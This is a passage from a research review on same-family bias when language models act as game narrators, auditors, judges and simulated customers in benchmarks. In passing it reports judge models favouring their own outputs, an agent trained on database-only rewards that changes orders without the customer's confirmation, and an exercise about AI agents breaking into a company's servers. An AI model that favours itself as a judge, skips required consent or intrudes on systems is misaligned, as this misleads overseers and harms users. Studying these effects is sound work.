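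The problem came mostly from how the models imagined the opponents. When the researchers gave the language models all seven players' orders, the success rate in Qwen3 8B's simulation fell to 55.6%, compared with 50.6% on replay. For GPT-6 Sol, the two rates were almost equal, at about 41%. A narrator faces the harder version of the task because it has to decide for itself how other people, such as the harbourmaster or a crowd, respond.

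This is evidence of over-optimism but not of a same-family effect, because none of the four simulators belonged to the same family as the player. The player and its six opponents ran on DipNet, a neural network that learned to imitate human Diplomacy players and is not a language model. The two Qwen models learned from the same collection of human games as DipNet, but GPT-6 Sol received no such training from the researchers and was just as optimistic. Ni and colleagues also tried a version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning, and again the plans succeeded far more often inside the simulator (85.2%) than on replay (46.4%).

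Another test suggests one way that sharing a model could matter. The player proposed several sets of orders, a Qwen model predicted the result of each, and the player chose the one with the best prediction. As the number of proposals grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain did not. The plan with the highest forecast tends to be one that the forecaster overrates. In Diplomacy, the rules determine the real result, so the error becomes visible. A forecasting player that shares its model with the narrator, as Alepruz probably did in the Concordia contest, lacks this check because the narrator may overrate the same plans.

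Ni and colleagues' set-up could test this directly. A language model would play the game twice, once with a simulator from its own model family and once with a simulator from another. Checking both simulators against the rules program would show whether the related one overrated the player's plans by more.

### Same-family and cross-family auditors

A designer could also keep a related narrator and have a second model check its rulings. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested such auditors on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue attached. Three kinds of cue supported a wrong answer by claiming that most people had chosen it (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority) or that the user believed it (sycophancy). A fourth kind added irrelevant information (distraction). The first model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The auditor, which was not warned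 about bias, then read the question, the cue and the first model's reasoning, and gave the final answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. Qwen 7B and Qwen 72B are a small and a large model from the same family.

| First model and auditor | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no auditor | 67.0 | 45.4 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 7B, then Qwen 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
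| Qwen 72B, no auditor | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 72B, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a same-family auditor is not enough, because GPT-4o's final answers were better than those of the all-Qwen pair on three of the four biases. But GPT-4o checked the large Qwen model, while the same-family auditor checked the small one. On authority bias, the same-family auditor added 28.6 points to its first model's score and GPT-4o added 16.3. The small model also had more errors to correct, so the larger gain doesn't show that same-family auditors are better. A fair test would give both auditors the same reasoning. Each figure also rests on only about 200 answers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

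The results show more clearly that not every auditor from another model family helps. Across all five cross-family auditors, the average score on bandwagon questions was 60.0%, well below Qwen 72B's 83.0% with no auditor. Kimi K2.5 was the worst auditor, and must have overturned a correct answer from Qwen in at least 43% of cases. It answered 87.5% of these questions correctly when it worked alone, so resisting a misleading cue is evidently a different skill from judging another model's reasoning about it.

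The best auditor depended on the bias, partly because the auditors had weaknesses too. GPT-4o often gives in to a user's opinion. It answered 59.5% of the sycophancy questions correctly when alone, and it could not correct Qwen on them. GLM-5 scored 88.5% alone and raised Qwen's result by more than 23 points. Wang and colleagues reached 88.4% on held-out questions by using GLM-5 for sycophancy and GPT-4o for everything else, compared with 82.4% using GPT-4o throughout and 80.5% with no auditor. Choosing auditors this way requires knowing in advance which bias a question contains.

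Greater distance between the models did not improve auditing. On Tieman and Markou's measure of behavioural similarity, GPT-4o was about as close to Qwen as another model from Qwen's family was, and Kimi was the most distant of all. The measure may predict which errors two models share when they work separately, but an auditor also has to resist the other model's argument. A narrator has to resist a player's arguments in the same way. A player can write "every fisherman here does it" into an attempt, and a narrator that accepts such claims will let the plan succeed, whatever model family the narrator comes from.

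## A refereed exercise replayed with the same dice and a different narrator

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much a narrator's rulings depend on which model makes them. The study had language models rule again on actions from finished games, with every die roll unchanged.

The methods come from wargaming. In the 1820s, umpires of the early wargame Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow, and wargamers have used both approaches ever since.

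The replayed exercise is about a real incident of July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, spend six turns dealing with the aftermath. The exercise is played nine times, once for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sets of die rolls, with 42 actions per game and 378 in all. The actions come from a fixed script, each with the player's stated chance of success, a list of points for and against, and the effects it will have if it works.

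The narrator has a narrower job here than in Concordia. It sets a target number and a modifier (a bonus or penalty), and the action passes if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. Epstein compared four ways of setting these numbers:

- *Rulebook*: a formula turns the player's stated chance into the target. The modifier is the number of points for the action minus the number against, up to 3 either way, with an adjustment for the player's resources. No model takes part.
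- *Adjusted rulebook*: a model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may change them within limits, giving its reasons.
- *Free ruling*: a model sets both numbers itself and treats the player's stated chance as one more claim.
- *Panel*: four models rule freely without seeing one another's answers, and the median of their implied chances of success decides.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each served as the single narrator. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 joined them on the panel.

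In the paper's example, a player claims a 60% chance of success. Under the rulebook, the target is (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9, which a roll of a 20-sided die meets 60% of the time. This action also has a +2 modifier, so a 7 is enough and the chance rises to 70%. The die shows 10, and the action passes with a total of 12. Gemini, ruling freely, sets a target of 12 with no modifier, which gives a 45% chance, and the same roll fails. The two rulings would disagree on any roll from 7 to 11, a quarter of all rolls.

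The script continues regardless of what the narrator decides, so a changed outcome can't be due to a player behaving differently. But one input does vary, since each narrator sees its own earlier rulings in the game, and an early difference may influence a later one.

### Why a swap needs a repeat

A model's rulings vary from run to run, so Epstein had Opus and Gemini each rule on the same actions again. This measured each narrator's noise floor, which is the share of outcomes that change when it repeats its own work.

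| Share of outcomes that changed | Adjusted rulebook | Free ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 repeated | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Average of the two repeats, on the actions common to all runs | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| Gemini in place of Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Swap minus average repeat | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |

Under free ruling, replacing Opus with Gemini changed more than one outcome in six. The two models' ordinary inconsistency would account for more than four fifths of these changes, but a researcher who made the swap without a repeat might have attributed all of them to the change of family.

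The right comparison is the average of the two noise floors, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that, for one action and one roll, Opus would pass the action with probability *p* and Gemini with probability *q*. If the rulings are independent, then:

chance that Opus disagrees with itself = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

chance that Gemini disagrees with itself = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

chance that they disagree with each other = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

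The third minus the average of the first two is (*p* − *q*)². If the two narrators are interchangeable, this is zero, however erratic they are.

The square also makes the 3 points ambiguous. The models could always disagree on 3% of the actions and behave identically on the rest, or their chances of passing an action could differ by about 17 percentage points on every action, since 0.17 squared is about 0.03.

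The noise floor was 13.0 points higher under free ruling for Opus and 7.4 points higher for Gemini. The narrator had the same information under both methods, so the increase comes from letting it set the numbers without a starting point. Some inconsistency is likely whenever a model must give a firm verdict on a close case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem in judges that compare two answers, which often pick a winner even when their own average scores show little difference.

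### Why nine games are not enough

An excess of 3 points is about a dozen of the 378 actions, or little more than one per game. The effect of replacing Opus with Gemini also varied by game. Under the adjusted rulebook, it changed no outcomes in one game and six in each of two others.

Many of the 378 actions recur from game to game with different dice, so they are not independent evidence. Epstein therefore resampled whole games rather than single actions. The 95% interval for the excess is 0.5 to 6.1 points under the adjusted rulebook and −0.5 to 5.9 under free ruling. A stricter method, which recalculates the excess with each game left out in turn, gives intervals of −0.2 to 6.8 and −1.2 to 6.8, respectively. Both include zero, so the difference between the two narrators may be noise.

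The noise floor for Opus is also approximate. The repeats ran Opus inside an agent program that adds its own instructions, while the swap used Opus without that program. The true excess is larger than 3 points if Opus is steadier without the program, and smaller if it is less steady. The repeats also came six weeks after the first runs, and the developers may have updated the models in between. Other reasonable calculations of Opus's floor from the same repeats gave an excess of 2.0 to 3.7 points, but they don't solve either problem.

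### Changes that cancel in the total

Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions passed. The table below compares the rulebook with five other arrangements, all without the agent program. The last two columns are calculated from the number of changed outcomes and the change in the total.

| Narrator | Actions passed | Changed from fail to pass | Changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, adjusted rulebook | 265 | 7 | 13 |
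| Gemini, adjusted rulebook | 279 | 13 | 5 |
| Opus, free | 287 | 27 | 11 |
| Gemini, free | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Panel of four | 279 | 24 | 16 |

The panel changed the outcomes of 40 actions, more than one in ten, but the number of passes rose by only 8. Someone who checked the narrator by its pass rate would have seen a rise from 72% to 74% and probably found nothing wrong.

Epstein concludes that changing the narrator mainly changes which actions succeed and leaves the total roughly the same. This fits the panel better than the swap between free narrators. Opus passed 36 more actions than Gemini, and was more lenient in 51 of the 66 outcomes on which they differed. By the formula above, leniency towards everybody of that size (9.5 percentage points) accounts for about 0.9 of the 2.8 points of excess. This leniency isn't a fixed trait of either model, because under the adjusted rulebook Gemini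 passed 14 more actions than Opus.

Changed outcomes can overturn a conclusion that depends on only a few of them. One of the exercise's published findings, that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, depends on 15 rulings across the nine games. The agents did this in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed every time a narrator repeated its rulings. Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depends on 190 rulings. The players did this in all nine games on every narrator's first run, and in eight on one of the repeats.

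### What the 3 points say about kinship

Replacing Opus with Gemini changes the narrator's family, but the players followed a script instead of being run by a model, so neither narrator ruled on a player from its own family. The same-family effect *m* in the earlier formula for a player's score therefore never applies. The 3 points reflect how differently the two narrators treat the same scripted players and are not an estimate of *m*.

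The 3 points aren't an upper limit on how much a narrator favours its relatives either. Opus and Gemini could agree about every scripted action and still each favour a player that writes as it does. The script also prevents an early favour from having later consequences. The 3 points aren't a lower limit, because two narrators can disagree often without either favouring its relatives.

Counting changed outcomes is a poor way to detect favouritism because it ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a related narrator is 10 percentage points more likely than an unrelated one to pass each of a player's actions. The player would average ten more successes per hundred attempts, which could decide a game. Yet the share of changed outcomes would exceed the noise floor by only 0.10 squared, or 1 percentage point, which is too little to detect in nine games. A test should instead compare how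 many actions each player passes under each narrator.

The replay could do this if Claude and Gemini models both wrote actions. Opus and Gemini could then each rule on all of them with the same rolls, and the crossed comparison would give *m*. With 189 actions from each family, and 17.5% of outcomes changing with the narrator, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, just enough to detect a bonus of 5 points if the actions were independent. Repeated actions like those in these games would make the estimate less certain.

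A further refinement would separate what a player attempts from how it describes the attempt. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) provides a suitable design, based on a horror role-playing game in which the narrator decides whether an action needs a die roll or succeeds automatically. The researchers combine each intention with one of four styles: neutral, an appeal to authority, false logic, or leaving something out. The rules determine the correct ruling for each intention. Replacing those styles with the ordinary phrasing of models from several families would show whether a narrator waives required rolls more often for models from its own family.

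### Panels from several families

Taking the median of a panel's rulings can weaken one member's favouritism, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme an outlying ruling is. On one action in Epstein's replay, the four members' rulings implied chances of 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the median was 65%. If the member at 50% had favoured a relative and given it 75% instead, the median would have risen to 70%, and no higher even if that member had given 100%. A single narrator with the same bias would have raised the player's chance by the full 25 points.

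In the replay, no member dominated the panel. Removing one member and taking the median of the rest changed 3.8% of outcomes and moved the implied chance of success by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Replacing Opus with Gemini as the only free narrator moved it by 20.4 points. But this comparison favors the panel, because removing one of four members is a milder change than replacing the only narrator, and because the remaining members' rulings stayed exactly the same, whereas the swap included both narrators' noise. Nobody repeated the panel's rulings or replaced a member with a fifth model, so the panel's noise floor is unknown.

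The panel also gave no useful warning about doubtful rulings. Disagreement among its members barely correlated (0.02) with whether the outcome differed from the rulebook's. The members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

With scripted players, the replay can't show whether a panel reduces favouritism, so the evidence for that comes from models used as judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then checked the verdicts against the real results. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' code. With a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell to about 4. Some of the remaining gap may be because GPT-5's mistakes are subtler and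 would mislead any judge. On a second benchmark, which tested whether answers followed instructions, the vote didn't clearly reduce favouritism towards any one member.

Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of panels mainly to accurate members and less to mixing model families. Their regression supports this only weakly, because it predicts the members' average bias when they judge alone, not the bias of their joint vote, so it doesn't show that a designer can ignore family when choosing a panel.

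A mixed panel is less useful for correcting mistakes that models share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

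9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At the same correlation, a panel of four is equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that mixing model families did not make judges' errors independent. This limits how much a panel can improve a simulation's realism, but it is less relevant to fairness between players. If each narrator favours only models from its own family, the other panel members can still outvote it, even when the whole panel is wrong about a fact such as how long mackerel keep.

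Fairness then depends on who sits on the panel. Epstein's panel would give a player running on Claude one related narrator and a player running on GPT none. *Who Judges Matters* found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across families, although this figure includes the effect of every difference between the judges, not only favouritism. A panel could give each player's family one seat or exclude all the players' families, but excluding them becomes difficult when the cast is large and mixed.

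### Rules that leave less room for favour

The adjusted rulebook made both narrators more consistent, but a consistent narrator may still be unfair. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that almost always repeat their verdicts while strongly favouring an answer because of its position on the page. A narrator that approved every action by its relatives would also be biased, yet its noise floor would be zero.

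A better argument for rules is that they can cap the bias. On a 20-sided die, each point on the target or modifier is worth 5 percentage points. If the rules let a narrator move the total by at most two points, it can't raise a relative's chance by more than 10 percentage points. A narrator without such a rule has no limit. Rules can cap bias in scoring too. If a model's judgement supplies 15% of a score and code supplies the rest, changing the model can move the score by at most 15% of the scale, though that may still reorder players with similar totals.

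Rules that only list what to consider may not help much. Marking criteria made little difference to the medical judges in Ansari and colleagues' study. Pombal and colleagues used coding tests with objectively right answers, but the judges had to work out those answers themselves, which left room for favouritism.

A fixed answer seems to matter more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended exam questions and graded both models' answers. With the full marking scheme, which included an official answer for most questions, the choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variation in scores. Applying the crossed comparison to the average marks gives a same-family effect of about −0.5 points out of 100, which is effectively zero.

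Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the scheme missing. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answers made no measurable difference. Removing the official answers as well cut the graders' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means graders are interchangeable, and raised marks by 7.4 points out of 100. These results concern agreement, so they don't show whether favouritism returned, but they suggest that a designer should give a narrator a number to start from, not just an instruction to weigh realism or plausibility.

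How closely a narrator keeps to the rulebook's target depends on the model. Under the same instructions in Epstein's replay, Gemini kept it in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in only 16.4%. Opus was still more consistent, so a designer can't judge consistency by how often a narrator follows the rulebook. A firm limit on the size of each adjustment would cap the bias of both models.

Tight rules can also give players a new way to gain an advantage. Under this rulebook, an action's chance of success is the player's stated chance, plus a bonus when the player lists more points for the action than against it. The scripted players claimed an average chance of 58.5% and received 74.3%. In a live game, a model that habitually claimed 80% where its rival claimed 60% would get a 20-point advantage on every action, whichever family the narrator came from.

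## Simulated customers that share a model with the agent they test

Benchmarks for customer-service agents use rules instead of a language model to judge success. In tau-bench, a widely used example, one language model answers for a shop, an airline or a phone company, and another plays the customer. The model under test, called the agent, corresponds to the player in a simulation. The customer is a partial narrator. Its messages determine what the agent learns and when the conversation ends, but it doesn't decide whether the agent succeeded.

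*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation from its Japanese version of the benchmark. A customer has ordered a desk lamp and wants the cheapest one in stock instead. The model playing the customer gets these details from private instructions. The agent has to find the order, search the list of lamps, get the customer's agreement and call the tool that changes the order. It does so and refunds the difference of 2,698 yen.

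*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the original benchmark's scoring, which doesn't use a model. A program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had to be told. An agent that orders the wrong item fails, however charming its messages are. Judge models' preference for familiar prose therefore can't directly affect the score, and any effect of the customer and agent sharing a model family can arise only through their conversation. For example, a customer from the same family might phrase its requests in a way the agent misreads less often, or supply a detail when the agent needs it.

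Phrasing can matter a lot even under a check of this kind. Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and two models from different companies probably write more alike than these two groups of people do. Still, the result makes it plausible that an agent does better with a customer whose language it handles well.

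### Several customers for one agent

Seshadri and colleagues also kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

| Customer | Relation to the agent | Tasks completed | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Identical | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Different developer | 67.0% | 3.3 |
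| Kimi K2 Thinking | Different developer | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Different developer | 75.9% | 3.5 |

GPT-4o did slightly worse with itself as the customer than with the other three customers on average. This doesn't rule out a same-family effect, because GPT-4o may be a difficult customer for every agent, and tests with a single agent can't separate that difficulty from a same-family effect. The largest gap in the table, 8.9 points, is between two Claude customers, neither related to the agent. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 plays a customer better or its training data included the benchmark's tasks.

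Scores varied less from run to run with GPT-4o as the customer than with Sonnet 3.7, so a closer match between agent and customer may make results more stable. But three runs are very few for comparing standard deviations. If the two customers were equally stable, a difference at least this large would still appear nearly a quarter of the time. Even if the difference is real, GPT-4o could be a consistent customer for any agent. Testing a second agent from another family would help show whether it is.

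Stable results can also be wrong. Seshadri and colleagues picked the 18 tasks for the human study by running GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each. On tasks where this pair failed every time, GPT-4o succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where the pair succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with the participants only 39.0% of the time. Part of the first gap is expected, since a model that fails a task five times in a row may still sometimes complete it. The second gap is harder to explain this way. No other customer model went through the same comparison, so it is unknown whether an unrelated model would resemble people more closely.

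*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with seven simulated customers on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the customer. It scored lowest with GPT-5.4 mini, and its score with GPT-4.1 mini, the only other OpenAI customer, tied for second lowest at 72.0%. These low scores may not be due to the shared developer, because both customers are small, cheap models, and the highest scores came with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect of GPT-5.4 mini also varied by task. The agent's scores with it were by far the lowest on airline and shop tasks, but in banking only one customer led to a higher score. Running a Claude or Gemini agent with the same seven customers would show whether GPT-5.4 mini also lowers the scores of agents from other developers.

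### How far a customer can matter without any kinship

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon trained an open model of that name. They tested an early version of it and three other agents with three simulated customers played by Claude, and each agent attempted every task four times. The table gives the percentage of retail attempts that succeeded.

| Customer | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
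|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 86.4 |

Every agent did best when Sonnet 5 played the customer, and the same was true in the airline and telecom tasks. Sonnet 5 is an easier customer than the other models. None of the agents is a Claude model, so the table has no same-family pairs and can't show whether sharing a family with the customer affects an agent's results.

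Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5 as the simulated customer raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3's by 7.3. A shared model family cannot explain the difference, since neither agent is from the same family as the customers, and the two agents even share a base model. If Sonnet 5 had been related to GLM-4.5-Air and Sonnet 4 to INTELLECT-3, the same scores would have given a same-family effect of (23.7 − 7.3) / 2, or 8.2 points. So when a table has only one agent from each family, an apparent effect of several points may just mean that some agents score higher with some customers for reasons unrelated to family.

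The agents' rankings changed less than their scores when the simulated customer changed. In telecom, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three customers. In retail, Rufus-Air came first each time, though by only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5 as the customer. In the airline tasks, Nemotron led with two of the customers and Rufus-Air with the third.

### A table that crosses families

Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison that the other studies lack. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, they ran the same agents with two models playing the customer, Qwen3-235B and GLM-5.2, and included agents from both models' families. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains, from airlines to basketball, and gives each simulated customer an emotion such as frustration or relief. The averages below weight the ten domains equally, and the gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

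| Agent | Relative among the customers | With the Qwen customer | With the GLM customer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GLM | 51.9% | 78.6% | 26.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen | 49.9% | 73.6% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen | 36.0% | 55.6% | 19.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | None | 49.3% | 74.1% | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | 55.9% | 77.5% | 21.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | None | 35.1% | 54.7% | 19.6 |
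| MiniMax M2.7 | None | 38.6% | 57.0% | 18.4 |

Every agent scored higher with the GLM customer, by about 18 points or more. That shared gain is much larger than any effect that could come from the agent and customer being related. Someone who looked only at GLM-5.3's row could have attributed its whole 26.8-point gain to that relationship.

GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B are the best pair for the crossed comparison, because they scored almost the same with the Qwen customer. GLM-5.3 gained a relative when the customer changed and Qwen3.8 lost one, so the difference between their gains is twice the same-family effect:

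2m = 26.8 − 23.6 = 3.2

An m of 1.6 points is small, and the true value may be zero. Across the ten domains, m ranges from about −8 points in banking to almost 10 in the movie tasks. If we treat the domains as independent samples, the 95% interval for m is roughly −2 to 5 points.

Kimi and DeepSeek, which don't share a model family with any of the simulated customers, provide a second check. Kimi gained about 3 points more than DeepSeek, almost exactly the margin between GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, so a difference of this size can appear without a shared model family. Replacing Qwen3.8 with Qwen3-235B Thinking raises the estimate of m to 3.6 points, but Qwen3-235B Thinking is a weaker agent, and the weaker agents in the table gained less regardless of family.

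Unlike in tau-bench, a dissatisfied customer in this benchmark can also break off the conversation, which counts as a failure if the task is unfinished. When to do so is again a matter of judgment, and a customer might be more patient with an agent that writes the way it does. Early exits probably didn't decide many results. About 7% of the 7,048 conversations that Singh and colleagues generated as training material, with a Qwen model on each side, ended this way.

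The tasks may also favor Qwen agents, because Singh and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to write them and try them out. A Qwen agent would have that advantage with both customers, so it cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other.

### A customer's mistakes with its own model

Yano and colleagues looked for a same-model effect earlier, in the customer's behaviour. They needed a model to play the customer in J-tau and wanted to be sure it would not treat an agent running on the same model better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is unrelated to the models involved, read the conversations and marked the customer's errors, such as inventing facts or stopping too soon. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the customer made an error serious enough to affect the result.

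| Customer | GLM-5.2 as agent | Qwen3.5 397B as agent | Qwen3.5 9B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 50.0 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3 | 52.3 | 41.7 |

In the top row, the GLM customer made no fewer errors with the GLM agent than with the others. Yano and colleagues therefore found no sign of bias towards its own model and chose it as the benchmark's standard customer.

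The top row alone is not quite enough, because GLM-5.2 might be an agent that draws more errors out of any customer. The first two rows and columns allow for this, since each of those two models plays both parts:

2m = (23.9 − 22.1) − (50.0 − 45.6) = −2.6

Simulated customers made serious errors in about 1.3 percentage points fewer conversations when the agent ran on the same model. When errors of every severity are counted, the rate was 0.1 points higher. Both differences are close to zero, which supports Yano and colleagues' conclusion. The comparison also tests the closest possible match, since the customer and agent run on identical models. It does not directly measure how often the agent succeeded, because Yano and colleagues did not publish success rates for the nine pairs.

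The rows also help explain why the GLM customer was so much easier in Singh and colleagues' benchmark. That benchmark used GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-235B as customers, the models in the top and bottom rows here. At least in Japanese, the Qwen customer made serious errors more than twice as often as the GLM customer with every agent. An agent can't complete a task if the customer gives the wrong order number or leaves halfway through.

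GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the failed attempts by who was at fault. Each agent made 342 retail attempts with GLM-5.2 as the customer, and GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of the GLM agent's failures to the customer, compared with 16 of Qwen3.5 397B's. Sharing a model evidently did not prevent such failures. But Gemma 4 31B, an unrelated agent, had 37 of them, so sharing a model isn't a good explanation for the GLM agent's higher count either. In most of these failures, the customer had ended the conversation too early. When Yano and colleagues gave the customer its general guidelines in English instead of Japanese, the failures attributed to it fell to 12 for the GLM agent and 8 for the Qwen agent, so the language of that one prompt mattered more than whether the two sides shared a model.

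### Training with a familiar customer

Training can also adapt an agent to a particular simulated customer. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of Qwen3.5 4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its successes. One copy practised with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the customer and the other with the larger gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then tested both copies with both customers on 34 retail tasks, three times each.

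| Trained with | Passes through the training tasks | Tested with gpt-oss-20b | Tested with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four passes, each copy outscored the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, for an average familiarity bonus of 6.4 points. After eight passes, the bonus was −1.5 points. Variation between test rounds alone gives the first bonus an uncertainty of about 4 points and the second about 2.5, and Bao and colleagues trained each copy only once. They treat the differences as noise and don't conclude which customer is better to train with. If the change is real, the agents may have first learned habits that suited one customer and later learned to handle the task itself.

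The agent in this experiment is a Qwen model and both customers are OpenAI models, so the experiment concerns familiarity rather than kinship. It is still relevant to kinship because practising with another developer's model, like learning from its text, may give an agent an advantage that can't be seen from the developers' names.

Singh and colleagues' results provide a larger test of the same idea. The team trained three small Qwen models on successful conversations with the Qwen3-235B customer, then tested them with both customers. If the training had mainly taught the models that customer's quirks, they should have improved less with the other one.

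| Size of the trained agent | Improvement with the familiar Qwen customer | Improvement with the GLM customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 19.7 points | 25.2 points |
| 4 billion | 19.7 points | 20.2 points |
| 8 billion | 13.7 points | 17.5 points |

All three improved more with the unfamiliar customer, perhaps because the GLM customer makes fewer mistakes and so gives a better agent more chances to show its skill. That effect could be hiding a familiarity bonus, but the bonus can't have been the main source of the improvement, since the skills carried over so well.

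### What the database does not record

Checking the final database keeps the score from depending on a judge's opinion, but it misses much of what happens during the conversation. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each customer's conduct with its instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecom customer opened by stating its name and phone number, which removed a step the task was meant to test.

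These early disclosures had little effect on success. The agent's success rate was 4.3 percentage points lower on average when they occurred, but the direction of the difference varied between customers and domains. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had disclosed too much. A related customer could likewise do part of an agent's work by disclosing too much, and the success rate would hardly change. This matters most when the conversations are used to train another model, because that model would learn from an agent that had been given help.

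Bao and colleagues found a similar failure in the agent. They replaced some of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. When the marker replaced the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained agent made the change anyway 18% of the time, and an agent trained with a customer who was always audible did so 78% of the time. The reward in training depended only on the final database, so skipping the confirmation didn't lower it.

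A model can also influence a database-checked benchmark before any conversation begins. To find faulty tasks to repair, Yano and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 three times on each task in the airline and retail domains and looked closely at those it failed at least twice. They acknowledge that this check may reflect the biases of that one model. For example, a task that only Claude fails because of a flaw in the task may go unrepaired. Scoring also depends partly on a model. In J-tau, gpt-oss-120b judges part of the retail conversations and is also one of the agents being ranked.

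### Database checks and model judgment

Self-preference is easier to find when models judge conversations than when success is checked against a database. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges ranked their own simulated consultations more than half a place too high out of eight. In the database-checked results, the only usable estimate of the effect on success is 1.6 points, and the true effect could well be zero. This difference is plausible because familiar wording may sway a model judge but cannot change which item the agent ordered.

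The comparison is not conclusive. The interval for the database-checked effect reaches 5 points, about the size of the favouritism that *Who Judges Matters* found when models compared written answers. Singh and colleagues could therefore have missed a real effect of that size. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, and a place in a ranking can't be converted into a percentage of completed orders.

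The error rate measured for a simulated customer may depend heavily on which model judges it. Singh and colleagues used Qwen3-235B both to play the customer and to check failed conversations for statements the customer had invented. They report confirmed errors in 1.1% of failed attempts. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the same customer model and found serious errors in 42% to 52% of conversations. Some of this gap may arise because Singh and colleagues used the same model as judge and customer. But Yano and colleagues counted many more kinds of error, and their customer spoke Japanese, so most of the gap could have other causes.

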